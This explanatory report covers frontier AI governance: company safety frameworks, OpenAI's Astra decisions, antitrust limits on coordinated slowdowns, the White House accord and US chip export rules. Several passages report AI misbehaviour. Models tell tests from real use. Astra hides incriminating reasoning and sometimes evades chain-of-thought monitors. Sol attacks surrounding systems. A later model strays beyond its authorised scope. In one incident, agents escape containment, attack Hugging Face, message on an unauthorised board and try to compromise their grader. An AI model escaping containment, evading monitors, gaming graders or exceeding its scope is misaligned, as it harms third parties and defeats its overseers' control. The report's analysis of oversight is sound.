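# Who decides how powerful AI is governed

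## What has to be decided, and who can decide it

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, company policies and informal practices that shape how developers build the most capable AI models and how people use them. One such model can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas most older AI systems did a single job. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China build nearly all of these models. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) date the rush of government interest to 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, national governments, international organisations and ad hoc coalitions have all claimed some part in governing the technology.

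Developers build a frontier model in stages, and somebody can intervene at each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages. A developer first collects and cleans data. It then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, it refines the model for particular uses. Next, it combines the model with other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful content, releases the product and keeps updating it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can attempt it.

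### Six decisions

Most disputes in AI governance are about whether a developer may train a model, whether it may release the model and to whom, who inspects the model, who must report incidents, who pays for harm, and who may buy advanced chips.

The argument for intervening before training is that a model can do damage before anyone releases it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for public oversight, points out that thieves can steal an unreleased model and that a company can use one internally. But nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so rules usually use compute, the amount of computation that goes into training, as a proxy for danger. The paper cites an estimate that 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would probably exceed any training run up to 2023. Thresholds based on training compute have since become less reliable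 because developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which these thresholds do not count.

A developer can release a model to a small group of testers, sell access through an online service, or publish the weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Only publishing the weights is irreversible. Weights can also become public without the developer intending it. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its model LLaMA with researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the weights on public websites.

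Inspection means testing the model, the company's procedures or both. Developers do much of this themselves, and outside auditors or government institutes can do it too if they get access. Passing is weaker evidence than it appears. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that there is no established way to check a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable.

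Rules on incident reporting determine what a company must disclose after something goes wrong, to whom and how soon. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US securities regulator in the middle of that year. A reporting duty would limit the time between such an incident and its disclosure.

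Liability law largely determines who pays when AI causes harm. Courts can already apply ordinary contract and negligence law to AI, but a victim may struggle to show who was at fault: the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it or the user. If the victim bears the cost, the developer has less reason to prevent similar harm in the future.

Frontier training needs large numbers of chips, so a government that controls their export can slow or prevent training in another country. Developers can weaken this control by training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or by spreading training over many separate sites.

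### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time | A new model that leads the field in programming and science tests |
| Compute | The computing work that goes into training or running a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) | A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Dual-use technology | Technology with both peaceful and harmful or military uses | Protein-structure software that helps drug designers and could help makers of biological weapons |
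| Binding rule | A rule that a court or authority can enforce | A law under which a regulator fines a developer for concealing a serious accident |
| Voluntary commitment | A promise with no legal penalty for breaking it | The promise of 16 developers in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks |
| Technical standard | An agreed written specification of how to do or measure something | A common test of how well a model breaks into computer networks |
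| Licensing | A requirement to get an authority's permission before acting | A drug company's duty to win approval before it sells a new medicine |
| National forum | A commission, council, task force, hearing or citizens' assembly in which a country deliberates on AI policy, usually without power to decide | A parliamentary committee that questions AI executives in public |

A practice can move from one row of the table to another. Companies try something out, a standards body writes it down, and a legislature may then require it. In European product-safety law since the 1980s, legislators have set general requirements, such as that a product be sufficiently robust, and technical standards have specified what those requirements involve. The people who write a standard can therefore end up writing part of the law, which is why Kerry and colleagues want governments, businesses and civil society,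 especially from poorer countries, to have more access to the standards bodies.

Other commitments remain voluntary, such as the accord on internal controls that President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Görgen objects that the accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

Licensing is at the opposite end. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished licences to release AI, which resemble the approval of medicines, from licences to develop it. Development licences are rarer in other fields, though the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registers most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that regulation can entrench established companies. That warning deserves attention because several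 of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

### Four kinds of power

A body has the power to decide when it can choose an outcome and put it into effect. It has the power to block when it can stop or delay somebody else's choice but cannot impose its own. It has the power to advise when it can offer evidence or recommendations that the decision-maker may reject. It sets the agenda when it determines which questions decision-makers take up and which answers they consider. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* makes a related distinction between the "levers" an actor holds and the "pathways" through which others influence their use. Deciding and blocking are levers in this sense, while advising and agenda-setting influence how someone else uses a lever.

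By default, developers hold most of the power to decide. Where no binding rule applies, a company chooses what to train, when to release it and how much to disclose, often under a safety framework it wrote itself. Executives also put proposals for regulation on the policy agenda. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-run regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, and the heads of several rival companies praised the idea.

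Heads of government and their agencies can block AI products, and can decide how AI is governed where a law authorises them to. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. The department had no standing procedure for deciding the terms on which such models should be available.

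Legislatures make binding rules, create agencies and pay for them. Courts interpret those rules, award damages and can overturn an agency's order, but they act only when somebody brings a case. Sub-national governments, such as the American states, can often legislate for their own territory unless national law displaces their laws (pre-emption).

International bodies mostly advise and set agendas. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined the United Nations and other forums in which companies and civil society groups sit alongside governments. He concluded that states remain the decisive actors in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out agreements. Most of these agreements are soft law, meaning commitments that no court enforces. Expert panels have an even narrower role. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations,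 and the national nominees who advised them gave only technical feedback.

### Why the question is contested

The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025. Outsiders depend on what these companies disclose, and United Nations University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing training code, dataset sizes and similar details for several of their largest systems. An index of company transparency gave xAI and Midjourney 14 points out of 100. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, written by the index's compilers, attributes the differences between companies' scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency. There are good reasons for some secrecy, since details of a model can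 help thieves and competitors, but it means regulators have to judge a product by its maker's account of it.

Legal authority belongs to states. A developer can bind itself but not its rivals, so if it delays a release for further tests, it may lose customers to a less careful company. A state can impose the same delay on every company within its jurisdiction, but it needs the companies' knowledge to do that well.

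AI's effects extend beyond the borders that limit each government's authority. Almost two thirds of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and about a quarter from China, so most governments face the consequences of models built in other countries. Because many products run on the same few models, one fault can appear in hospitals, banks and schools in several countries at once.

### How to judge who should decide

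Five criteria recur in the argument: competence, legitimacy, speed, independence and reach. The best body by one criterion is often not the best by another, and much of the disagreement is about which criterion should come first.

Competence means understanding the technology well enough to foresee what a decision will do. Developers have an advantage here, though a smaller one than might be expected, because they cannot reliably predict which abilities a new model will acquire or explain why it gives a particular answer. They can measure some dangerous abilities, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that abilities are easier to evaluate than risk. An engineer has no special authority on how likely an attack is or how much damage society should tolerate.

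Those questions raise the issue of legitimacy, which is whether the people affected by a decision accept that it was rightly made. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, asks that governance be representative, transparent and accountable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the technology's benefits, and Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that trade. She also cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction. The poll shows demand for public action, but not which public body should act. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, would give a say to teachers, local residents and others who live with the results, and notes that OpenAI itself has called for key decisions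 to be made through democratic processes.

Speed matters because frontier models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. But a legislature that acts before it has enough evidence may lock in an ineffective rule. The executive branch can act faster than a legislature, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, consider such presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making.

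A decision-maker is independent when it does not stand to gain from a particular answer. AI developers most plainly lack this independence. Drug makers may not judge for themselves whether their products are safe to release. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, an opinion article in The Business Times, claims that the same is true of every industry except AI, but makers of many ordinary goods certify their own products. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, wants AI companies' decisions to serve the public interest (Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*). Public bodies can also lose their independence through capture, in which the companies they supervise steer them towards the companies' own interests. A regulator that lacks expertise is more exposed to capture because it relies on those companies for information. Anderljung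 and colleagues suggest waiting periods before officials may work for companies they regulated, and including a wide range of interest groups in rule-making.

Reach is the share of the relevant developers, users and victims that a decision covers. An international body looks best on this criterion, and Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have both called for one resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Kerry and colleagues prefer a network of overlapping institutions. They think that no single body could keep up with the technology, and that duplication allows some efforts to fail without the others failing too. But a network has gaps, and a company may move to the country with the weakest rules. Common rules close those gaps, but they require long negotiations and leave less room for countries to experiment.

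### An invented case

Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working code to exploit them. In the developer's own tests, the model breaks into 40 of 100 practice networks, up from 5 for the previous model. A hospital's security staff could use it to find and repair weaknesses, but a criminal gang could use it to shut the hospital down. The developer plans to start selling access to the public in six weeks and believes a rival is three months behind.

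The developer has the most options. It can release the model as planned, train it to refuse dangerous requests, sell only to customers whose identity it has verified, or keep the model to itself. It can also give software makers and hospitals a head start, much as security researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until the affected company has fixed it. Every restriction costs revenue, and the rival may not adopt the same one.

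A government agency with licensing power can refuse permission or attach conditions, such as an outside test or a limit on who may buy. Without that power, it can negotiate, decline to buy the product for government use, or apply a law that legislators wrote for another purpose and risk losing in court. The agency also needs staff who can tell whether 40 networks out of 100 is alarming, or it will have to ask the developer.

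The legislature is unlikely to pass a law in six weeks. It can hold a hearing, demand the test results and make the release a public issue, and it can write rules for the next model. A court could halt the release only if someone with a legal claim asks for an order. The developer may also go to court to overturn the agency's refusal. If a gang later attacks the hospital, the hospital can sue, but it must show that the model made a difference to an attack the gang might have managed anyway.

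If national law leaves room, a sub-national state could require the developer to report attacks that affect the state's residents, or sue the developer under local consumer law. But banning sales within the state would not stop attackers operating from elsewhere. Foreign governments can likewise close their markets to the model, but their hospitals could still be attacked with it if they run software the model has learned to break.

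A national forum might recommend that defenders get the model 90 days before everyone else, but the developer and the agency would be free to ignore the recommendation. It becomes harder to ignore if a minister adopts it or journalists ask why nobody has. An international body could circulate the test results so governments without their own experts learn of the danger. It could also propose a common test for later models, but it could stop this release only if states had already given it that power.

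All of this assumes that the developer keeps the model on its own computers, where it can still cut off a customer or withdraw the product. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, and neither the developer nor a court can recall the copies.

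## What the companies decide for themselves

In a safety framework, a developer promises to take certain precautions before going further if a model proves able to do certain dangerous things. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of these promises are voluntary, but laws have begun to address the same issues. OpenAI (2026) published a companion document in May on how its practices match new requirements in California and the European Union.

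### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause harm on that scale: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. It stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm.

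Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

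Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with warning levels it set in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. If the results are unclear, it can order slower studies, such as laboratory work or attacks by human experts. It treats every score as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find abilities that the testers missed.

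The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold based partly on the scores. If it decides the model has, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguard addresses each route, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

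The difficulty is deciding what counts as "adequate". OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance would meet this test.

The committee then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions, and only the board can overrule the chief executive. After sign-off, OpenAI publishes a summary of its tests and reasoning, which it may redact. It brings in outside testers when it thinks a model warrants them.

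Anthropic's arrangement was similar under the May 2025 version of its policy. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but did not need the consent of either. The board could still overrule them through its ordinary authority over the chief executive. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board.

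### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI first had to deal with a possible Critical model in August 2026. After several days of tests on Astra, then unreleased, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. These precautions were expensive, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety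 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many Astra and cyber-related projects were still waiting to meet the new standard.

The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. In another test, it found and used two unreported flaws.

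In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough for release. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The public would get a restricted version, while a small group of testers, and later approved defenders, would get the advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

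OpenAI made these measurements itself, and a refusal rate of 91.5% leaves 8.5% of requests for other defences to catch. One of those defences, monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, had become weaker. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the finding did not change its decision to release Astra.

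OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level had less effect than its wording suggests. In August, when OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out a Critical rating, it stopped part of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, the company was still planning the update.

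OpenAI made the opposite choice about the next version. In late September Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a company can hold back a valuable product because of its own test results. But OpenAI was free to release the model anyway, and it can still set a different bar for the one after it.

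### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI has a comparable exception. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without similar safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

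There is a reasonable argument for such exceptions, because a careful company that pauses when a careless competitor is about to sell the same dangerous ability protects few people and loses customers. But each company judges for itself how close its rivals are, and nearly every company can point to a rival to justify an exception. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) calls the companies' frameworks serious efforts that are all limited because each firm sets its own thresholds and level of transparency.

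### The Hugging Face incident and the call to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, recounts that about 1,200 agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system grading them. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model.

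OpenAI later wrote that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That is somewhat reassuring about the products, but it also shows a weakness in the frameworks. Their main checkpoint was release, and this attack came from an internal test and harmed another company.

The incident turned a technical question about testing into a political one. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to a Townhall article by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that companies were using AI to build its successors faster than safety research could keep up. He cited the July attack as proof that existing safeguards were insufficient. He wanted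 companies to slow down without stopping. He proposed that they first give independent evaluators access much like an employee's and then coordinate their pace with one another, with governments eventually cooperating worldwide.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, backed the call the same day. According to Thayer, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft followed within days. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse it. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That incentive is weaker when the victim is not a customer, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

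### Why a joint slowdown raises antitrust questions

Anthropic breaks no competition law if it decides by itself to wait six months before training its next model. An agreement with OpenAI and Google that all three will wait could be illegal, because customers might have to wait longer for a better model. The Sherman Act, the basic American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that such an agreement could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

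A good motive may not be enough to make an agreement to slow AI development legal under competition law. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the companies should have proposed common safety procedures and treated slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is less worried because he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end, and that the law protects restrictions that serve a legitimate collaboration.

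Companies can also break the law by agreeing on a common level of safety, if the agreement keeps them from exceeding it. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

Companies face less antitrust risk when they exchange warnings. In 2014 the US authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, the Biden administration withdrew the more general federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the next administration had not replaced them by the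 summer of 2026.

Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought his company could continue its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind without a waiver. But as described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, those talks seem to have been about cooperating on safety rather than agreeing to slow down. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would likewise protect the sharing of information about serious AI threats, not an agreement to slow down.

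Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, suspects that the companies want protection from competitors. He said in September that asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together should make everyone "deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Their objections are reasonable for a broad exemption, which the largest developers could use to preserve their lead. The objections are weaker for exchanging details of an attack, which also helps smaller firms if they receive the information.

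### The White House accord

The agreement that President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026 deals with controls, not pace. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of its text. Each company undertook to do four things:

- monitor its models during training and use, especially for abilities related to cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems;
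- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. Thayer describes the accord as a commitment to embed outside evaluators inside the developers, as Amodei had asked. The accord's wording is weaker than that, because a company can work with an external auditor without giving the auditor permanent access.

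Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Microsoft did not, although Nadella had supported the call to slow down. Neither did Cohere or any Chinese developer. These companies did not necessarily refuse, since the White House may not have invited them all.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legal duty. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and negotiate what the examination covers. Publicly listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow common standards and answer to a public regulator.

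On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. The White House announced dates afterwards, CNA reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
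| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because journalists can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to learn whether the audit is any good. The auditors may start a month before the minimum standards exist, and those standards are internal. The board meeting is only an aim, and the White House announced no penalty for missing any of the dates.

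### Knowledge, speed and who sets the terms

Companies have the strongest claim to make a decision when only they have the facts. OpenAI ran the tests on Astra, concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical abilities, and announced this the next day, along with a pause in some of the work. To do the same, a public agency would have needed access to the unreleased model, staff who understood the results, and the legal power to order a pause.

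Supporters of self-regulation also doubt that governments can keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Thayer prefers the accord to years of rulemaking by agencies, and fears that a complete stop would let China catch up. Avoiding rulemaking saved time, but less than Thayer's comparison implies. The six companies signed more than two months after the July attack and gave themselves another three months to hire auditors, though any of them could have hired auditors without an accord.

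Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, makes a more basic objection in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), arguing that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In an earlier article on the administration's national AI policy, he wrote more bluntly, "Power does not regulate itself." OpenAI's framework partly supports his argument. The company chose the definition of severe harm that excluded persuasion, and it decided when Astra became Critical and which safeguards were enough. These choices may all have been right, but nobody outside the company had the authority to correct them.

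Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks that self-regulation can work if people outside the companies help define safety. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicts that the six companies would measure how far AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and whether people can control it. Security agencies would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. If the companies set up a joint regulator, he would admit hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups as a separate class of members. These members could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer when the companies rejected their advice.

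Outside members would widen the definition of safety, but they could not make a company comply. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) therefore recommended in July that governments accept the standards AI executives had offered to develop, but only if public bodies and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. The accord's signatories agreed that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

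## The United States: president, Congress and states

The White House accord leaves enforcement to the companies that signed it, but federal and state governments can do more. A president can act within hours under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and several states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. Congress could override both, but it has not yet passed a comparable law.

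### What a president can do alone

An executive order can direct federal agencies to use powers they already have but cannot create new ones, so presidents have had to look for older statutes that happen to fit AI. In a memorandum on those statutes, the Institute for Law & AI ranks the Defense Production Act and export controls as the most useful, ahead of emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. It also concludes that existing powers could not support a complete system for licensing chips and models.

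In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of powerful AI models to report how they trained and secured them, who held the weights, and what testers found when they attacked the models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president steer industry for national defence, and used a section that allows the government to demand information from companies. The Commerce Department had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of an industry, so a continuing duty to report was unusual. Some Republicans and industry groups questioned whether it was legal.

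President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and about a year after the department began requiring reports. He did not need a vote in Congress, a public comment period or any finding that the reports were useless.

Another section of the same Act could ease the antitrust problem that troubled the companies in September. It lets a president approve voluntary agreements between firms in the interest of national defence, and it gives those firms a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI lists agreements to pause or pace large training runs as a possible use. A president who wanted a coordinated slowdown could therefore sponsor one without waiting for Congress to pass a waiver.

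In theory, the Defense Production Act would let a president allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions, but no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Emergency economic powers mainly concern foreign threats and dealings with foreigners, so they are better suited to restricting a foreign customer than a training run in Texas.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued an order under export law covering Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), any foreign person would need an export licence to use either model, even inside the United States. This requirement included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order made Anthropic switch off both models for all its customers.

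The government acted because a company it trusted, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June and said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Neither side explained what had changed technically (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the default.

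For nearly three weeks, the Commerce Department ran something close to a licensing system for Fable, a model already on sale. It published no standard that Fable had failed or later met, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented harm or only interrupted a business. Such an order would also do little about a model with public weights, because export rules generally do not apply to software that its maker has published for everyone.

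The government can also use its position as a customer to put pressure on AI developers. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. A federal judge paused it, but an appeals court refused to do so in the parallel case. Developers that sell to the government have reason to fear such a label even if a court later overturns it.

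Testing is the mildest of these tools. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models, largely by agreement with the developers. At present it can tell the Commerce Secretary what a model does, but it cannot order a developer to change anything. The Biden administration founded the center as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the center will likely handle any future federal AI regulation and wants Congress to fund it properly (*The Congress that could decide AI*).

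### The chip rule of 16 November 2026

The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to prevent this.

The rule regulates the rental of computing power indirectly, by regulating the supply of chips to data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

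Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company, and a site in South Korea that shares its workload rents the company 400 more. Neither site reaches the threshold alone, but the rule counts linked sites together, so the supplier needs a licence. This is still true if the company rents through a subsidiary or an intermediary, because the rule follows ownership up to the ultimate parent. A foreign data centre with chips already in place must also get permission when it starts serving such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

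The Commerce Department expects suppliers to know their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to say who its users are, the department presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence in any case, because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. American companies in those five countries are exempt if they file monthly reports. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

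The same document repealed a broader Biden-era rule that would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. The Commerce Department had announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it on the books for well over a year. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). An administration can suspend a regulation simply by not enforcing it, whereas undoing Biden's executive order required a signature.

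The administration has also loosened chip controls. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the new rule that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

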